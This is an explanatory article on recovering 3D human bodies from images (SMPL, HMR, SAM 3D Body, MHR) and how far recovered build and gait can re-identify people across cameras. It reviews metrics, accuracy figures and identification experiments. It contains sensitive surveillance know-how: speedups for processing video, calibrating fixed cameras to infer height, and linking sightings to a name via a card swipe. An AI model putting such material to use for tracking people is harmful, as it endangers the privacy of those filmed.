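# Surveillance and re-identification risks from recovering 3D human bodies in images

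## What a 3D body recovered from an image contains

Human mesh recovery estimates a person's 3D pose and body surface from an image or video. Researchers in graphics and computer vision developed it for uses such as animation, biomechanics and robotics. Most current systems are monocular, meaning they need only one ordinary camera. They return a mesh, which is a surface made of thousands of small triangles, along with the short list of numbers that generates it. This matters for surveillance because some of those numbers describe a person's build, and others describe, frame by frame, how the person moves. People differ in both, and both can be visible when the face is not. Whether the numbers preserve those differences depends on what the software recovers and the method it uses.

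### From a photograph to a surface

A street photograph shows a woman in a long coat walking, with two other people behind her. A person detector first draws a box around each person. The software cuts out the woman's box, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to a neural network, which turns the pixels into a grid of features (numbers that summarise what is visible in each patch). A second part of the network converts the features into three groups of numbers. The pose parameters describe how each joint is bent at that moment. The shape parameters describe her height, girth and proportions. The camera parameters relate her body to the lens, so that software can draw the resulting 3D mesh of her body over the photograph.

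After that, the system does not analyze the image any further. A body model, which is a fixed mathematical function, takes the pose and shape parameters and always returns a complete surface. *End-to-end Recovery of Human Shape and Pose* (Kanazawa, Black and colleagues, 2017) describes a network built to infer the whole body even where an object hides part of it or the frame cuts it off, and later systems do the same. If a parked car hides the woman's legs and her coat covers her waist, the mesh still includes both. A recovered body therefore mixes measurement with guesswork based on other people's bodies, and the mesh does not show which parts were guessed.

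### SMPL

SMPL, short for Skinned Multi-Person Linear model, is the body model behind most of this research. Loper, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *SMPL*, started from an artist's mesh with 6,890 vertices (the corner points of the surface) and a skeleton of 23 joints. Two formulas define the model. Here β is the list of shape parameters and θ the list of pose parameters:

T(β, θ) = T̄ + Bₛ(β) + Bₚ(θ)

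M(β, θ) = W(T(β, θ), J(β), θ)

The first line adjusts a body in a neutral rest pose. T̄ is the average body, Bₛ(β) shifts its vertices to give it a particular build, and Bₚ(θ) adds small corrections for the bulges and creases that bending produces. In the second line, J(β) places the joints to fit that build. The skinning function W then rotates each body part around its joints by the angles in θ, using fixed weights for how strongly each bone moves each vertex. The result, M, is the posed surface.

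The pose list has 72 numbers, three for the rotation at each of the 23 joints and three for the direction the whole body faces. The shape list can have any length, and ten is a common choice. Each number is a weight on one direction in which human bodies vary, so with ten numbers, Bₛ(β) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β₁₀S₁₀. Loper and colleagues found the directions S from scans of about 1,700 men and 2,100 women, using principal component analysis, which picks out the few directions along which a set of examples varies most.

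β is attractive for recognising people because it should stay the same when a person moves. Loper and colleagues tested a version of this by fitting the shape to one scan of a person, freezing it, and checking how closely changes in pose alone could reproduce that person's other scans. SMPL was slightly more accurate on average than the older model they compared it with. However, they used high-resolution 3D scans. A photograph gives much less information, partly because a tall person far away and a short person nearby can look the same size.

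A recovered 3D body also takes up little storage. Kanazawa and colleagues describe a person with 85 numbers: ten for shape, 69 for the joints, three for overall rotation and three for the camera. At four bytes per number, each body takes 340 bytes, so a million would fit in 340 megabytes.

### From fitting to regression

The first fully automatic systems were slow. *Keep it SMPL* (Bogo et al., 2016) introduced SMPLify, in which a neural network finds the person's joints in the image and an optimiser then adjusts β and θ until the model's joints, projected into the image, line up with the detected ones. According to Kanazawa and colleagues, this used 14 joints and took 20 to 60 seconds per image. Joint positions reveal limb lengths but very little about girth, so SMPLify estimated the rest from the correlations SMPL had learned between body parts. *Keep it SMPL* claimed only an "approximate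 shape".

Kanazawa and colleagues removed the fitting step. Their network, HMR, estimates the 85 numbers directly from pixels, in real time once it has a box around the person. Training it was difficult because few everyday photographs come with true 3D measurements. They used photographs with hand-marked 2D joints and penalised the network whenever the projected joints missed the marks. Many impossible bodies can pass that test, so they added a discriminator, a second network that learns from real 3D bodies to reject implausible ones. They say this discourages HMR from producing people with unusual body shapes. That is sensible for animation but a handicap for identification, where unusual bodies are the most useful, because a system that pulls its guesses toward ordinary builds will make different people look more alike.

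In *Humans in 4D*, Goel, Pavlakos and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the HMR network with transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and added a tracker. Their standard measure, mean joint error, is the average distance between each estimated joint and its true position after software aligns the two bodies at the hips. On 3DPW, a widely used set of videos of people in everyday surroundings, they reported errors of 130.0 mm for HMR and 81.3 mm for their preferred version. Another version reached 70.0 mm but did worse on unusual poses, and they described such benchmarks as "very saturated".

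In *SAM 3D Body*, Yang, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the accuracy of Meta's newer system, also called SAM 3D Body, to data. They assembled about seven million annotated images and used a vision-language model to search for difficult ones, such as acrobatics, poor light and people partly out of frame. They report an error of 54.8 mm on 3DPW, down from 81.3 mm, but this comparison overstates the improvement because they trained on part of 3DPW and Goel and colleagues did not. EMDB gives a fairer comparison because neither team trained on it, and there the error fell from 118.5 to 61.7 mm.

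### What SAM 3D Body returns

SAM 3D Body estimates the camera parameters and a person's pose, surface shape and skeleton, including the hands and feet. It separates the skeleton from the surface shape because it uses Meta's own body model, the Momentum Human Rig (MHR), instead of SMPL. A user can guide it by marking joints or supplying a mask of the person, which helps when two people overlap.

SMPL computes the joints from the surface, so changing one shape parameter can alter both girth and bone length. *MHR* (Ferguson, Osman and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its skeleton has 127 joints and 204 parameters, of which 136 describe pose and change in every frame. The other 68 set limb lengths and similar proportions, which the model treats as constant for one person throughout a recording. Another 45 numbers describe the surface around the skeleton (20 for the body, 20 for the head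 and five for the hands) and cannot change height or limb length.

MHR can thus use 113 numbers that should stay fixed while a person moves, whereas SMPL systems commonly use ten. The amount of identifying information does not increase in proportion, because many of the numbers describe the hands and skull, and a number that software guesses from a blurred figure in a coat adds nothing. Separating bone length from body shape is still useful, because bone length does not change when someone gains weight. Pose is also of interest, and *MHRGait* (2026) already uses sequences of MHR poses to recognise people by their walk.

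The published accuracy figures are little help in judging any of this. They measure how far the estimated joints and surface points lie from their true positions, so a wrong shoulder angle adds error at the wrist even when every bone length is correct. One popular variant rotates and rescales the estimated body to fit the true one before measuring, which removes any error in height. SAM 3D Body scores 33.2 mm on 3DPW by that measure. In a study where 7,800 participants chose which of two meshes better matched a photograph, SAM 3D Body beat its strongest rival on 83.8 percent of the images. This tests how well a mesh fits the picture, and a body of the wrong size can fit very well if it is also placed at the wrong distance.

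Errors broken down by condition are more useful for thinking about surveillance. Yang, Kukreja and colleagues tested SAM 3D Body on synthetic images and footage from studios with more than 100 cameras, similar to some of its training material. Its mean joint error was 38.8 mm for people viewed from above, a common angle for security cameras, hardly worse than the 35.2 mm for ordinary views. CameraHMR, a competing system from 2025, had an error of 91.1 mm from above. When the frame cut off much of the body, SAM 3D Body's error rose to 113.7 mm. Its error was also higher for very thin people (45.7 mm) and very heavy people (41.1 mm) than for people of average build (31.4 mm), so it is least accurate on some of the builds that would stand out most in a crowd. Its developers say it may also model children's bodies poorly.

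SAM 3D Body may no longer be the most accurate system. *DreamHMR* (2026), published in October, reports the lowest error on every metric of the usual benchmarks. A month later, *CADENCE* (2026) still listed SAM 3D Body among the strongest systems on 3DPW.

### Speed and cost

The original SAM 3D Body is too slow for live video. In *Fast SAM 3D Body*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured its speed at about one frame per second on a workstation graphics card, including the time to find people in the frame. They raised this to between six and eight frames per second, up to 10.9 times as fast, without retraining the model. The original estimates the body, uses the result to locate the hands, processes each hand, and then estimates the body again. The fast version locates the hands at the start with a small pose detector, so it can process the body and both hands in one batch. It also skips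 the second body estimate and some intermediate calculations. Mean joint error on 3DPW rose from 54.8 to 59.5 mm when both versions received hand-drawn boxes.

They also replaced the conversion from MHR to SMPL, which took hundreds of optimisation steps per person, with a small network that runs more than 10,000 times as fast. The conversion matters because much existing software is built for SMPL, including much of what is used in research on recognising people.

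In *InstantHMR*, Adjel, Chalabi and Bonnet (2026) trained a compact model using only the annotations that Meta published with SAM 3D Body. It recovers a body in 5.5 milliseconds on a Samsung Galaxy S23 phone and in 0.98 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, with some loss of accuracy. An hour of video at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames. With one person in view, the original SAM 3D Body would take about 25 hours to process it and the fast version about three. InstantHMR on the graphics card would take a minute and a half, not counting the time to find the person in each frame.

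Most organisations could not collect and annotate seven million images, but anyone with the published weights can start from the trained model. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (2026) fine-tunes part of SAM 3D Body on its own data, then trains a faster model to imitate the fine-tuned one. Meta approves requests for the weights by hand, though LibreYOLO, a third-party project, hosts an identical copy with similar access controls. Some designs now also take little computing power to train from scratch. *Multi-HMR 2* (2026) describes a system that finds several people at once, recovers their bodies and produces features for tracking them, and that can be trained on a single graphics card in about a week.

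### What people use it for

Most of the demand for 3D body recovery comes from uses other than surveillance. Loper and colleagues designed the SMPL body model to work in animation software and game engines. Yang, He and colleagues steered a humanoid robot by having it copy a person in front of one camera, with a delay of 65 milliseconds. They also used 40 recorded demonstrations to teach a robot to pick up a box, squat and step sideways, which it managed in 80 percent of trials. Adjel and colleagues list biomechanics and exergames (video games that the player controls by exercising) as applications.

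In medicine, *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026) describes running SAM 3D Body on one workstation to process routine videos of patients with involuntary movements. *Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices* (2026) converts recovered joint rotations into the angles clinicians use, and mentions gait screening at a kiosk as a live application. A camera that recognises passers-by from their gait could start from the same sequence of poses as such a kiosk.

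### Detecting, tracking, re-identifying, naming

Public discussion tends to confuse four things that software can do with a person in an image. Detection locates the person. Tracking follows them from frame to frame in one continuous recording. Person re-identification finds them again in images from other cameras or times, without necessarily identifying them by name. Naming links them to a record of who they are.

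Human mesh recovery requires people to be detected first, and it already improves tracking. The tracker in Goel and colleagues' system stores each person's pose, position in 3D space, and the colours of the visible body surface. It predicts each of these for the next frame and matches the predictions to the people it then detects, so it can pick someone up again after they pass behind a pillar. On PoseTrack, a standard test, it confused one person with another 421 times, compared with 541 for the system it builds on. Position contributes more to this than pose does, and the tracker does not use build. Better 3D recovery can therefore improve tracking even when no one treats the body as a biometric.

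If the woman in the coat turns a corner and appears on a different camera 20 minutes later, her predicted position no longer helps software recognise her. The colour of her coat still does, until she takes it off. Finding her again the following week requires features that last, and her build and walk are the obvious candidates. Naming her then requires a stored record with her name attached, but it need not be a record of her body. If one camera in the chain overlooks a door where she swipes a staff card, the name from the card can be attached to all the other sightings.

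### How researchers score recognition

Nearly all the evidence about recognition comes as one of a few measures, which are easy to confuse. The gallery is the stored set of known people, and the probe is the new image or video matched against it. Software gives each comparison a similarity score.

Verification means deciding whether two recordings show the same person. An operator sets a threshold and accepts every pair that scores above it. The true accept rate (TAR) is the share of genuine pairs (same person) accepted, and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs (different people) accepted. Both depend on the threshold, so a TAR can't be interpreted without its FAR. Suppose five genuine pairs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, while one of ten impostor pairs scores 0.75 and the rest score below 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 accepts three genuine pairs and one impostor pair,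 which gives a TAR of 60 percent at a FAR of 10 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.78 rejects the impostor pair but also loses a genuine pair, which gives a TAR of 40 percent at a FAR of zero.

Closed-set search assumes that the person in the probe is somewhere in the gallery, and its accuracy is measured by how high she ranks in the results. Rank-k accuracy is the share of probes whose true match is among the k most similar entries. Suppose the gallery holds five people and the true matches for four probes rank first, first, third and fifth. Rank-1 accuracy is then 50 percent, rank-3 accuracy is 75 percent, and rank-5 accuracy is 100 percent, as it must be with five people. Gallery size therefore matters a great deal. Random guessing gives a rank-1 accuracy of 20 percent with five people and 0.1 percent with a thousand.

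Re-identification researchers often also report mean average precision, because a gallery may hold several images of the same person. If a probe's two true matches rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all probes.

In open-set search, the person may not be in the gallery, as is normal for a camera in a public place. The system has to raise an alarm for people in the gallery and for no one else. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that raise an alarm. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. If 200 people who are not in the gallery walk past and two set off an alarm, the FPIR is 1 percent. If ten people in the gallery walk past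 and the system misses four, the FNIR is 40 percent at that FPIR.

Even with an FPIR of 1 percent, the same system would produce six correct alarms and about a thousand false ones in a day at a station used by 100,000 people, ten of them on the list.

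## How far body shape can identify a person

Body shape can link recordings of a person from different cameras and days only if software estimates much the same body each time, and if that body differs from the ones it estimates for other people. This is difficult because a single image leaves a person's size uncertain, clothes cover the body, and recovery software tends to estimate unusual bodies as closer to average than they are.

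### Size, distance and the lens

In the simplest model of a camera, a person's height in the image is

h = f · H / Z

where H is their true height, Z is their distance from the camera and f is the focal length, which sets the magnification. Someone 180 cm tall at ten metres and someone 162 cm tall at nine metres therefore appear equally tall. Working back from h to H requires both f and Z, and software has to estimate whichever of them nobody has measured.

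*BLADE* (2024) describes single-image recovery as having potentially infinite solutions, and says earlier methods reached reasonable ones by relying on the regularity of human bodies. For example, about 95 percent of men are between 163.2 and 193.6 cm tall, and 95 percent of women are between 150.6 and 178.8 cm. A guess near the middle of either range is enough to place a believable figure in a scene, but it doesn't help distinguish people of the same sex from one another.

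Cropping a person out of a picture and rescaling the crop discards clues about distance, so some newer methods give the network more information about the camera. *MetricHMSR* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second image, the same size as the crop, in which each pixel holds the direction of the light ray that reached it. That direction depends on the person's position in the picture and on the focal length, which another network estimates if it is unknown. Training also penalises errors in body height. Adding the ray directions reduced the mean joint error on 3DPW from 57.2 to 55.0 mm, though this measures the positions of joints, not the person's height.

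Yang and colleagues tested SAM 3D Body separately on images in which a person's scale was ambiguous. Its mean joint error on these images was 51.2 mm, about half that of two strong competitors (104.8 and 102.3 mm). Rotating and rescaling each estimated body to fit the true one reduced the error to 27.7 mm, so some of the original error must have come from bodies that were the wrong size or facing slightly the wrong way.

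Surveillance operators have an advantage over someone working from a stray photograph because they can measure a fixed camera's focal length and position once, then calculate a person's distance from where their feet touch a known floor. Single-view metrology, a technique from around 2000, estimates a person's height from the vanishing points in a scene and one reference object of known height. The ambiguity between size and distance is therefore most severe in images from unknown cameras.

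### Clothes and average bodies

Even when the scale is known, girth is hard to estimate from joint positions. Choutas, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accurate 3D Body Shape Regression using Metric and Semantic Attributes* that a person's joints stay in the same places when they gain weight. A silhouette contains more information about girth, but it shows the outline of the clothes, so software that fits a body to it tends to make the body too large. In *An Empirical Study of Monocular Human Body Measurement Under Weak Calibration* (2026), a loose garment led one method to estimate a 29-inch waist as 37 inches.

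Choutas and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared their own network, SHAPY, with an earlier method that relies on outlines. The earlier method was more accurate on athletes in tight sportswear, but on people in everyday clothes its average waist error was 107 mm, compared with 69 mm for SHAPY.

When an image shows little about someone's build, a network trained to minimise its average error will do best by predicting a build near the middle of the population. Penalties for unusual bodies, like the one in HMR, and laboratory datasets with few people also push predictions towards the middle. *ShapeBoost* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods do particularly badly on very thin and very heavy people. Its method cuts people out of photographs, stretches or squashes them, and pastes them back, so that the network trains on a wider range of builds in natural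 clothes. This reduced shape error on the sportswear images from 12.1 to 11.4 mm.

Benchmarks can hide a network's drift towards average builds. *CameraHMR* (2024) notes that most benchmarks contain mainly average bodies, so a network that always guesses an average body will score well on them. The sportswear benchmark, SSP-3D, has more varied builds, but its scoring first rescales each estimated body to the true size, which removes errors in height.

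### Measured errors in height and girth

Choutas and colleagues built a benchmark without those faults, called Human Bodies in the Wild (HBW). They scanned 35 people in 3D and collected 2,543 photographs of them, some from a studio and some that the participants had taken in everyday life. The table gives average errors in millimetres on the 25 people reserved for testing. SPIN, from 2019, is a widely used successor to HMR.

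| Method | Height | Chest | Waist | Hips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 59 | 92 | 78 | 101 |
| SHAPY | 51 | 65 | 69 | 57 |
| ShapeBoost | 66 | 63 | 58 | 47 |

The error in height is about as large as it would be without any image. If heights follow a bell curve, the ranges in *BLADE* imply a standard deviation of about 7.8 cm for men and 7.2 cm for women. Guessing the average height for each person's sex would then give an average error of about 6 cm, compared with 5.1 cm for SHAPY and 6.6 cm for ShapeBoost. The comparison is rough, because the heights of 25 volunteers may vary more or less than those of the general population, and the networks were not given each person's sex. SAM 3D Body and other recent systems locate joints much more accurately than SPIN did, so the best current software probably estimates height better than this, though the improvement can't be calculated from joint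 errors.

Girth is hard to estimate from photographs even when people cooperate. *EasyFashion* (2026) describes a clothing-design system that uses front and side photographs of people who have agreed to be measured. Its estimates of men's waists were off by an average of 14.4 percent, or about 13 cm on a 90 cm waist. Its hip estimates were better, with average errors of 3.4 percent for men and 4.8 percent for women.

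### How much identity a measurement carries

Information theory offers a way to convert these errors into identifying power. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely candidates, so singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits. Suppose that a measurement varies across the population with standard deviation s, that each estimate adds a random error with standard deviation e, and that both follow bell curves. Suppose also that enrolment is exact, meaning that the gallery holds everyone's true value. One estimate then carries

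½ · log₂(1 + s²/e²) bits.

The formula compares the variance of estimates across the whole population, s² + e², with the variance of repeated estimates for one person, e². The square root of the ratio of the first to the second is roughly the number of groups into which the measurement can sort people, and the base-2 logarithm of that square root is the number of bits.

For example, if heights have s = 7 cm, an error of 5 cm gives ½ · log₂(1 + 49/25) = 0.78 bits, which is too little to sort people into two groups. An error of 1 cm gives 2.82 bits, enough for about seven groups. Reaching 20 bits would take about 25 independent measurements as informative as the first, or about seven as informative as the second. If the enrolled height also came from an image with a 5 cm error, the 0.78 bits would fall to 0.42.

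Smaller searches need much less information. Picking one person out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, and reducing 160 people to a shortlist of ten takes four. Even a rough estimate of height may help an investigator who already knows that a suspect was one of 30 people in a building.

In *Human Identification from Body Shape*, Godil, Grother and Ressler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made a similar comparison using 3D scans of real bodies. They examined how much the distances between fixed landmarks varied between people and within one person. They simulated the variation within a person by adding random noise to the landmarks. With a real camera, clothing, posture and viewpoint would also add to that variation.

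### Why more measurements help less than expected

Body measurements are correlated, so together they carry less information than the bits from one measurement multiplied by the number of measurements. Tall people tend to have long legs, arms and torsos, so leg length adds little information once height is known. Two measurements that each have a spread of 7 cm and an error of 5 cm would together carry 1.57 bits if they were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, they carry 1.25 bits, so the second adds 0.47 bits instead of 0.78.

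Measurements of real bodies are strongly correlated. Choutas and colleagues used body scans of men to test how well a few exact measurements predict the rest. Height alone predicted waist circumference with an average error of 10.2 cm, and adding weight reduced the error to 2.6 cm. If a man's height and weight were already known, the remaining uncertainty about his waist would therefore be smaller than the error in ShapeBoost's waist estimates, which averages almost 6 cm. By the formula above, a waist estimate from a photograph would then add only about 0.13 bits.

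*UMotion* (2025) reconstructs people's bodies and movements from sensors they wear. It determined a person's height to within 2.7 mm from the distances between the sensors. Also supplying the true height did not improve the reconstructed surface, which had an error of 6.3 mm with the true height and 6.1 mm without it. Supplying the person's weight reduced the error to 4.3 mm.

The body model itself can impose correlations between measurements. *Probabilistic Estimation of 3D Human Shape and Pose* (2021) found that changing one measurement by 5 cm in an SMPL body described by ten numbers causes large unwanted changes in several others. Two people who differ only in shoulder width, for example, may therefore receive nearly the same ten numbers.

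Errors in body measurements can also be correlated. If software places someone 5 percent too far away, it overestimates their height, leg length and arm length by 5 percent, and taking more measurements will not average this out. Dividing one length by another cancels the error but also discards the person's overall size, which is one of their more distinctive features.

### Why a constant bias need not matter

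A body measurement can be inaccurate and still be useful for matching a person across recordings. According to *Towards Metric-Aware Multi-Person Mesh Recovery by Jointly Optimizing Human Crowd* (2025), CameraHMR tends to underestimate height. If it estimated everyone as 4 cm too short, people who are 170 and 180 cm tall would measure 166 and 176 cm in every recording, and the 10 cm difference between them would remain. The bias makes matching less reliable when the estimates are compared with heights from another source, such as police records, or when the bias changes with the camera angle.

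Drift towards the average is more harmful, but only if it shrinks real differences more than it shrinks random errors. If software halves everyone's distance from the average height, the spread falls from 7 cm to 3.5 cm. If the random error stays at 5 cm, the estimate carries 0.29 bits instead of 0.78. If the random error also halves, no information is lost, because a matching system can double the differences to restore them.

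Some errors may even help identify people. If the software always adds 6 cm to one woman's waist because of the way she stands, that counts as an error on HBW but makes her easier to recognise. Matching experiments are therefore needed to measure how identifiable people are, because benchmark errors alone cannot show this.

### Training mesh recovery to identify people

*Human Body Model based ID using Shape and Pose Parameters* (Sundaresan, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment at SRI International, an American research institute. The system, HMID, builds on HMR, which turns an image into 2,048 features and estimates the body from them. HMID adds a layer that turns the same features into a signature for identifying the person.

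The network learns to identify people and reconstruct their bodies at the same time. Training penalizes it for confusing two people, for recovering a body whose outline strays from the person's silhouette, for putting joints out of place, and for changing the shape parameters within one video. The team also trained it on images they had blurred by shrinking them to as little as 48 pixels across. Once trained, the system needs only ordinary video.

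They trained and tested HMID on BRIAR, a collection of videos that includes distant and elevated cameras. In a preliminary test with 86 people, the gallery came from indoor videos and the probes from outdoor videos in different clothes. The results allow a comparison of what each part contributes:

| Version | Rank-10 accuracy | TAR at 1% FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, using the 2,048 features | 87.4% | 49.4% |
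| Same, without the body penalties in training | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Using only the ten SMPL shape parameters | 34.5% | 3.45% |
| Using both the features and the shape parameters | 82.8% | 44.8% |

The scores are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same 86 people to choose which version of the trained network to keep, but the gaps between the scores are large. Teaching the network about bodies helped it recognise people, but the shape parameters themselves performed poorly. Their rank-10 accuracy was 34.5 percent, roughly three times the 12 percent expected from random guessing among 86 people. Adding the shape parameters to the features made the results slightly worse.

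The final test used a gallery of 541 people and 6,598 probe videos. Rank-20 accuracy was 36.3 percent without the body penalties and 49.3 percent with them. Adding drone footage to the training data raised accuracy further, to 62.1 percent, but this gain did not come from the body model. At a false accept rate of 1 percent, the best version had a true accept rate of 38.9 percent, so it missed about three in five genuine matches.

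Since the 2,048 features come from ordinary images, they could include information about hair, skin or the face as well as build. The face does not seem to contribute much to accuracy, because on the harder recordings the best version had a rank-20 accuracy of 59.0 percent when faces were visible and 60.0 percent when they were restricted.

A long gap between recordings reduced accuracy more. Sundaresan and colleagues also tested HMID, without retraining, on an older dataset with 122 people in the gallery. When the recordings were close together in time, rank-1 accuracy ranged from 66.6 to 100 percent across ten test conditions. In two conditions with a six-month gap, it fell to 3.0 and 8.1 percent. Each of those two involved only 33 people, but the drop is large, and few adults change shape enough in six months to explain it. HMID most likely relied on things that do change, such as clothes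 or the look of the scene.

A method without a 3D model can do about as well at placing the right person on a short list. *Recognizing People by Body Shape Using Deep Networks of Images and Words* (2023) describes a network that learns to predict the words people would use for a body, such as "broad shoulders", and then learns to identify people. Sundaresan and colleagues report that the network reached a rank-10 accuracy of 88 percent on BRIAR with 60 people in the gallery, almost the same as HMID's 87.4 percent with 86. But its TAR at a FAR of 1 percent was 25 percent, compared with HMID's 49.4 percent. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different people.

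### Identifying people from joint distances

*Exploring the Discriminative Power of SMPL-Derived Body Proportions* (Šimún, Goldmann and Pluskal, 2026) tested more directly how well body proportions can identify a person without help from the rest of the image, something HMID does not show. The researchers recovered SMPL bodies with the published pose model from *Neural Localizer Fields for Continuous 3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation* (2024) and kept just over 20 distances between joints. They normalised these so that a person's distance from the camera would not matter. They then trained a small network to convert the distances into signatures that are close together for the same person and far apart for different people.

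The study used three public datasets covering 242 people. With clean 3D data and a gallery of 160 people, the correct person was among the ten best matches about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. When the study started from ordinary images, the correct person was among the top five more than 90 percent of the time. The team's summary gives no gallery size for the image result, so readers cannot tell from it how much accuracy was lost in going from clean 3D data to images.

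The result is compatible with the arithmetic of bits, since narrowing 160 people to a shortlist of ten takes only about four bits. Twenty bone lengths computed from the usual ten shape parameters contain at most ten independent numbers, which also limits how much information the distances can add to one another. Šimún and colleagues themselves call body proportions one of the least reliable biometrics and suggest using them only when nothing better is available.

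Joint distances have a practical advantage over girth because a coat changes them less. The team describes the method as unaffected by clothing, although a long coat can still hide where the hips and knees are. They also say that an operator can add new people to the gallery without retraining the network.

### Recognising someone in different clothes

Most work on person re-identification has avoided the problem of people changing clothes. Nguyen, Mantini and Shah, in *Temporal 3D Shape Modeling for Video-based Cloth-Changing Person Re-Identification*, note that the standard datasets cover short periods, so people wear the same clothes throughout. A network can score very well on these datasets by learning to recognise clothes. Body shape should be more useful when people change clothes, and several groups have tried adding it to ordinary image-based recognition.

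Three recognition systems use the 3D body in different ways. *SEAS*, by Zhu, Budhwant and colleagues, uses it as a training signal. During training, an extra component is trained to reproduce a detailed 3D reconstruction of the person from the recognition network's internal features, which forces those features to retain information about the body. The team then removes the component, so the finished system never recovers a 3D body. *ShARc*, by Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, uses the body as an input. It estimates a SMPL body in every frame and feeds it, along with silhouettes and skeletons, to a network for shape and movement, then combines that network's score with the score from a separate appearance network. SEMI, by Nguyen and colleagues, turns the body into a learned descriptor. It estimates the ten shape parameters while learning to tell people apart, and attaches a summary of them to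 the appearance features.

The table compares each system's rank-1 accuracy with and without the added component. For ShARc, that component is the entire network for shape and movement, including the silhouettes and skeletons.

| System | Dataset | Clothes | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS | Market1501 | same | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| SEAS | MSMT17 | same | 73.8% | 91.7% |
| SEAS | MARS (video) | same | 91.5% | 95.1% |
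| SEAS | LS-VID (video) | same | 77.7% | 90.5% |
| ShARc | BRIAR | changed | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| ShARc | MEVID | some changed | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| ShARc | CCVID | changed | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| SEMI | VCCR | changed | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| SEMI | CCVID | changed | 78.5% | 82.5% |

#### SEAS

Some of the accuracy gains from SEAS may have nothing to do with body shape. When it searches the gallery, SEAS replaces the features of each stored image with an average over several cameras, which can improve accuracy by itself. The fairest comparison is with CTL, an existing method that also averages the gallery. Adding SEAS to CTL raised rank-1 accuracy from 98.0 to 98.6 percent. Gains with other systems varied: on MSMT17, SEAS raised one system's score from 74.1 to 81.3 percent and another's only from 86.5 to 86.6 percent.

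The paper's headline claim is that SEAS reduces rank-1 errors by 1.4 percent for images and 2.5 percent for video. These figures are percentage-point gains over the best earlier method on each dataset, not over the same system without SEAS. For images, rank-1 accuracy rose from 96.9 to 98.6 percent on Market1501 and from 90.7 to 91.7 percent on MSMT17, an average gain of about 1.4 points. For video, the gains were 3.6 points on MARS and 1.3 on LS-VID, an average of about 2.5. The improvement is much larger as a share of the errors. On MARS, the error rate fell from 8.5 to 4.9 percent, a reduction of 42 percent.

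SEAS also tested using the 3D reconstruction as an extra input. On Market1501, this raised rank-1 accuracy by at most 0.2 points, compared with 4.5 points for the full method. None of these tests shows whether SEAS can recognise people who have changed their clothes.

#### ShARc

Shape added little when ShARc was tested on that harder task. On BRIAR, where the gallery and probe outfits always differ, rank-1 accuracy was 38.3 percent with appearance alone, 21.2 percent with shape and movement alone, and 41.1 percent with both. Adding shape and movement helped more on drone video, where accuracy rose from 30.7 to 36.4 percent, but did not help at 1,000 metres, where accuracy stayed at 10.5 percent.

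Blanking out the 3D body input (SMPL) cut the shape network's accuracy from 21.2 to 8.7 percent. This is weak evidence of how much the 3D body adds to what a silhouette already provides, because blanking out the silhouettes caused exactly the same fall, and blanking out an input that a network has learned to depend on can do more damage than training without it.

Appearance works better than shape even when the clothes have changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because converting video into silhouettes and SMPL bodies adds noise and loses detail, while a network that works directly with the images can learn which parts are useful. In two examples, the appearance network focused on the legs and arms of a walking person and on the waist and shoulders of someone standing still. Such a network may therefore be using body shape without producing a 3D body.

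#### SEMI

SEMI reported by far the largest gain when people had changed clothes. VCCR's test gallery contains 82 people who change clothes and 160 others who serve as distractors. Shape alone had a rank-1 accuracy of 24.7 percent, lower than appearance alone, but the two together reached 51.4 percent. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is smaller because it compares SEMI with 3STA, an earlier method that also combined appearance with 3D shape.

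Training the shape parameters to identify people mattered much less than how the system combines frames. Without the training penalty for confusing people, the combined system still reached 50.1 percent accuracy on VCCR. SEMI learns to give more weight to frames with a clear view, and when Nguyen and colleagues replaced this with a plain average, accuracy fell to 40.1 percent, barely above the 39.5 percent they got by adding shape parameters from ordinary HMR to the appearance features. Adding the HMR parameters improved on appearance alone by 6.7 points on VCCR, but by only 0.2 points on CCVID.

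It is also unclear whether SEMI uses body shape once it has been trained. Nguyen and colleagues describe a final signature that combines appearance and shape, but they also say that in testing they run only the basic image network and average its features. If the description of testing is right, the 3D body serves as a training signal, much as it does in SEAS.

CCVID is an easy test because people face the camera and their faces are clearly visible. On CCVID, ReFace, which combines face recognition with a method that learns to ignore clothes, had a rank-1 accuracy of 90.5 percent when people had changed clothes, compared with 82.5 percent for SEMI. VCCR is closer to ordinary surveillance footage, with people turned away from the camera or partly hidden. On VCCR, SEMI ranked the wrong person first for almost half of the probes, even though the gallery had only 242 people.

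## How recovered movement is used for gait recognition

Build alone identifies people only weakly, so researchers have also tried using how a recovered body moves from frame to frame. Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. Most systems use build as well as movement, since a walking clip shows both, and the strongest have usually worked from outlines extracted from the video, without a 3D body. Early attempts to add a 3D body gave mixed results. In 2026, poses from SAM 3D Body improved a strong outline-based recogniser by about seven or eight percentage points on three benchmarks and by about two on a harder one.

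### From a walking clip to a match

Gait recognition software detects a person in a video, tracks them through the clip and reduces each frame to a simpler description, most often a silhouette. A neural network turns each description into features, which the system then combines across all the frames. *OpenGait* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple recogniser called GaitBase that combines them by keeping the largest value each feature reaches anywhere in the clip. GaitBase then divides the result into horizontal strips from head to foot and converts each strip into a list of numbers. Together, the lists form a signature of the person.

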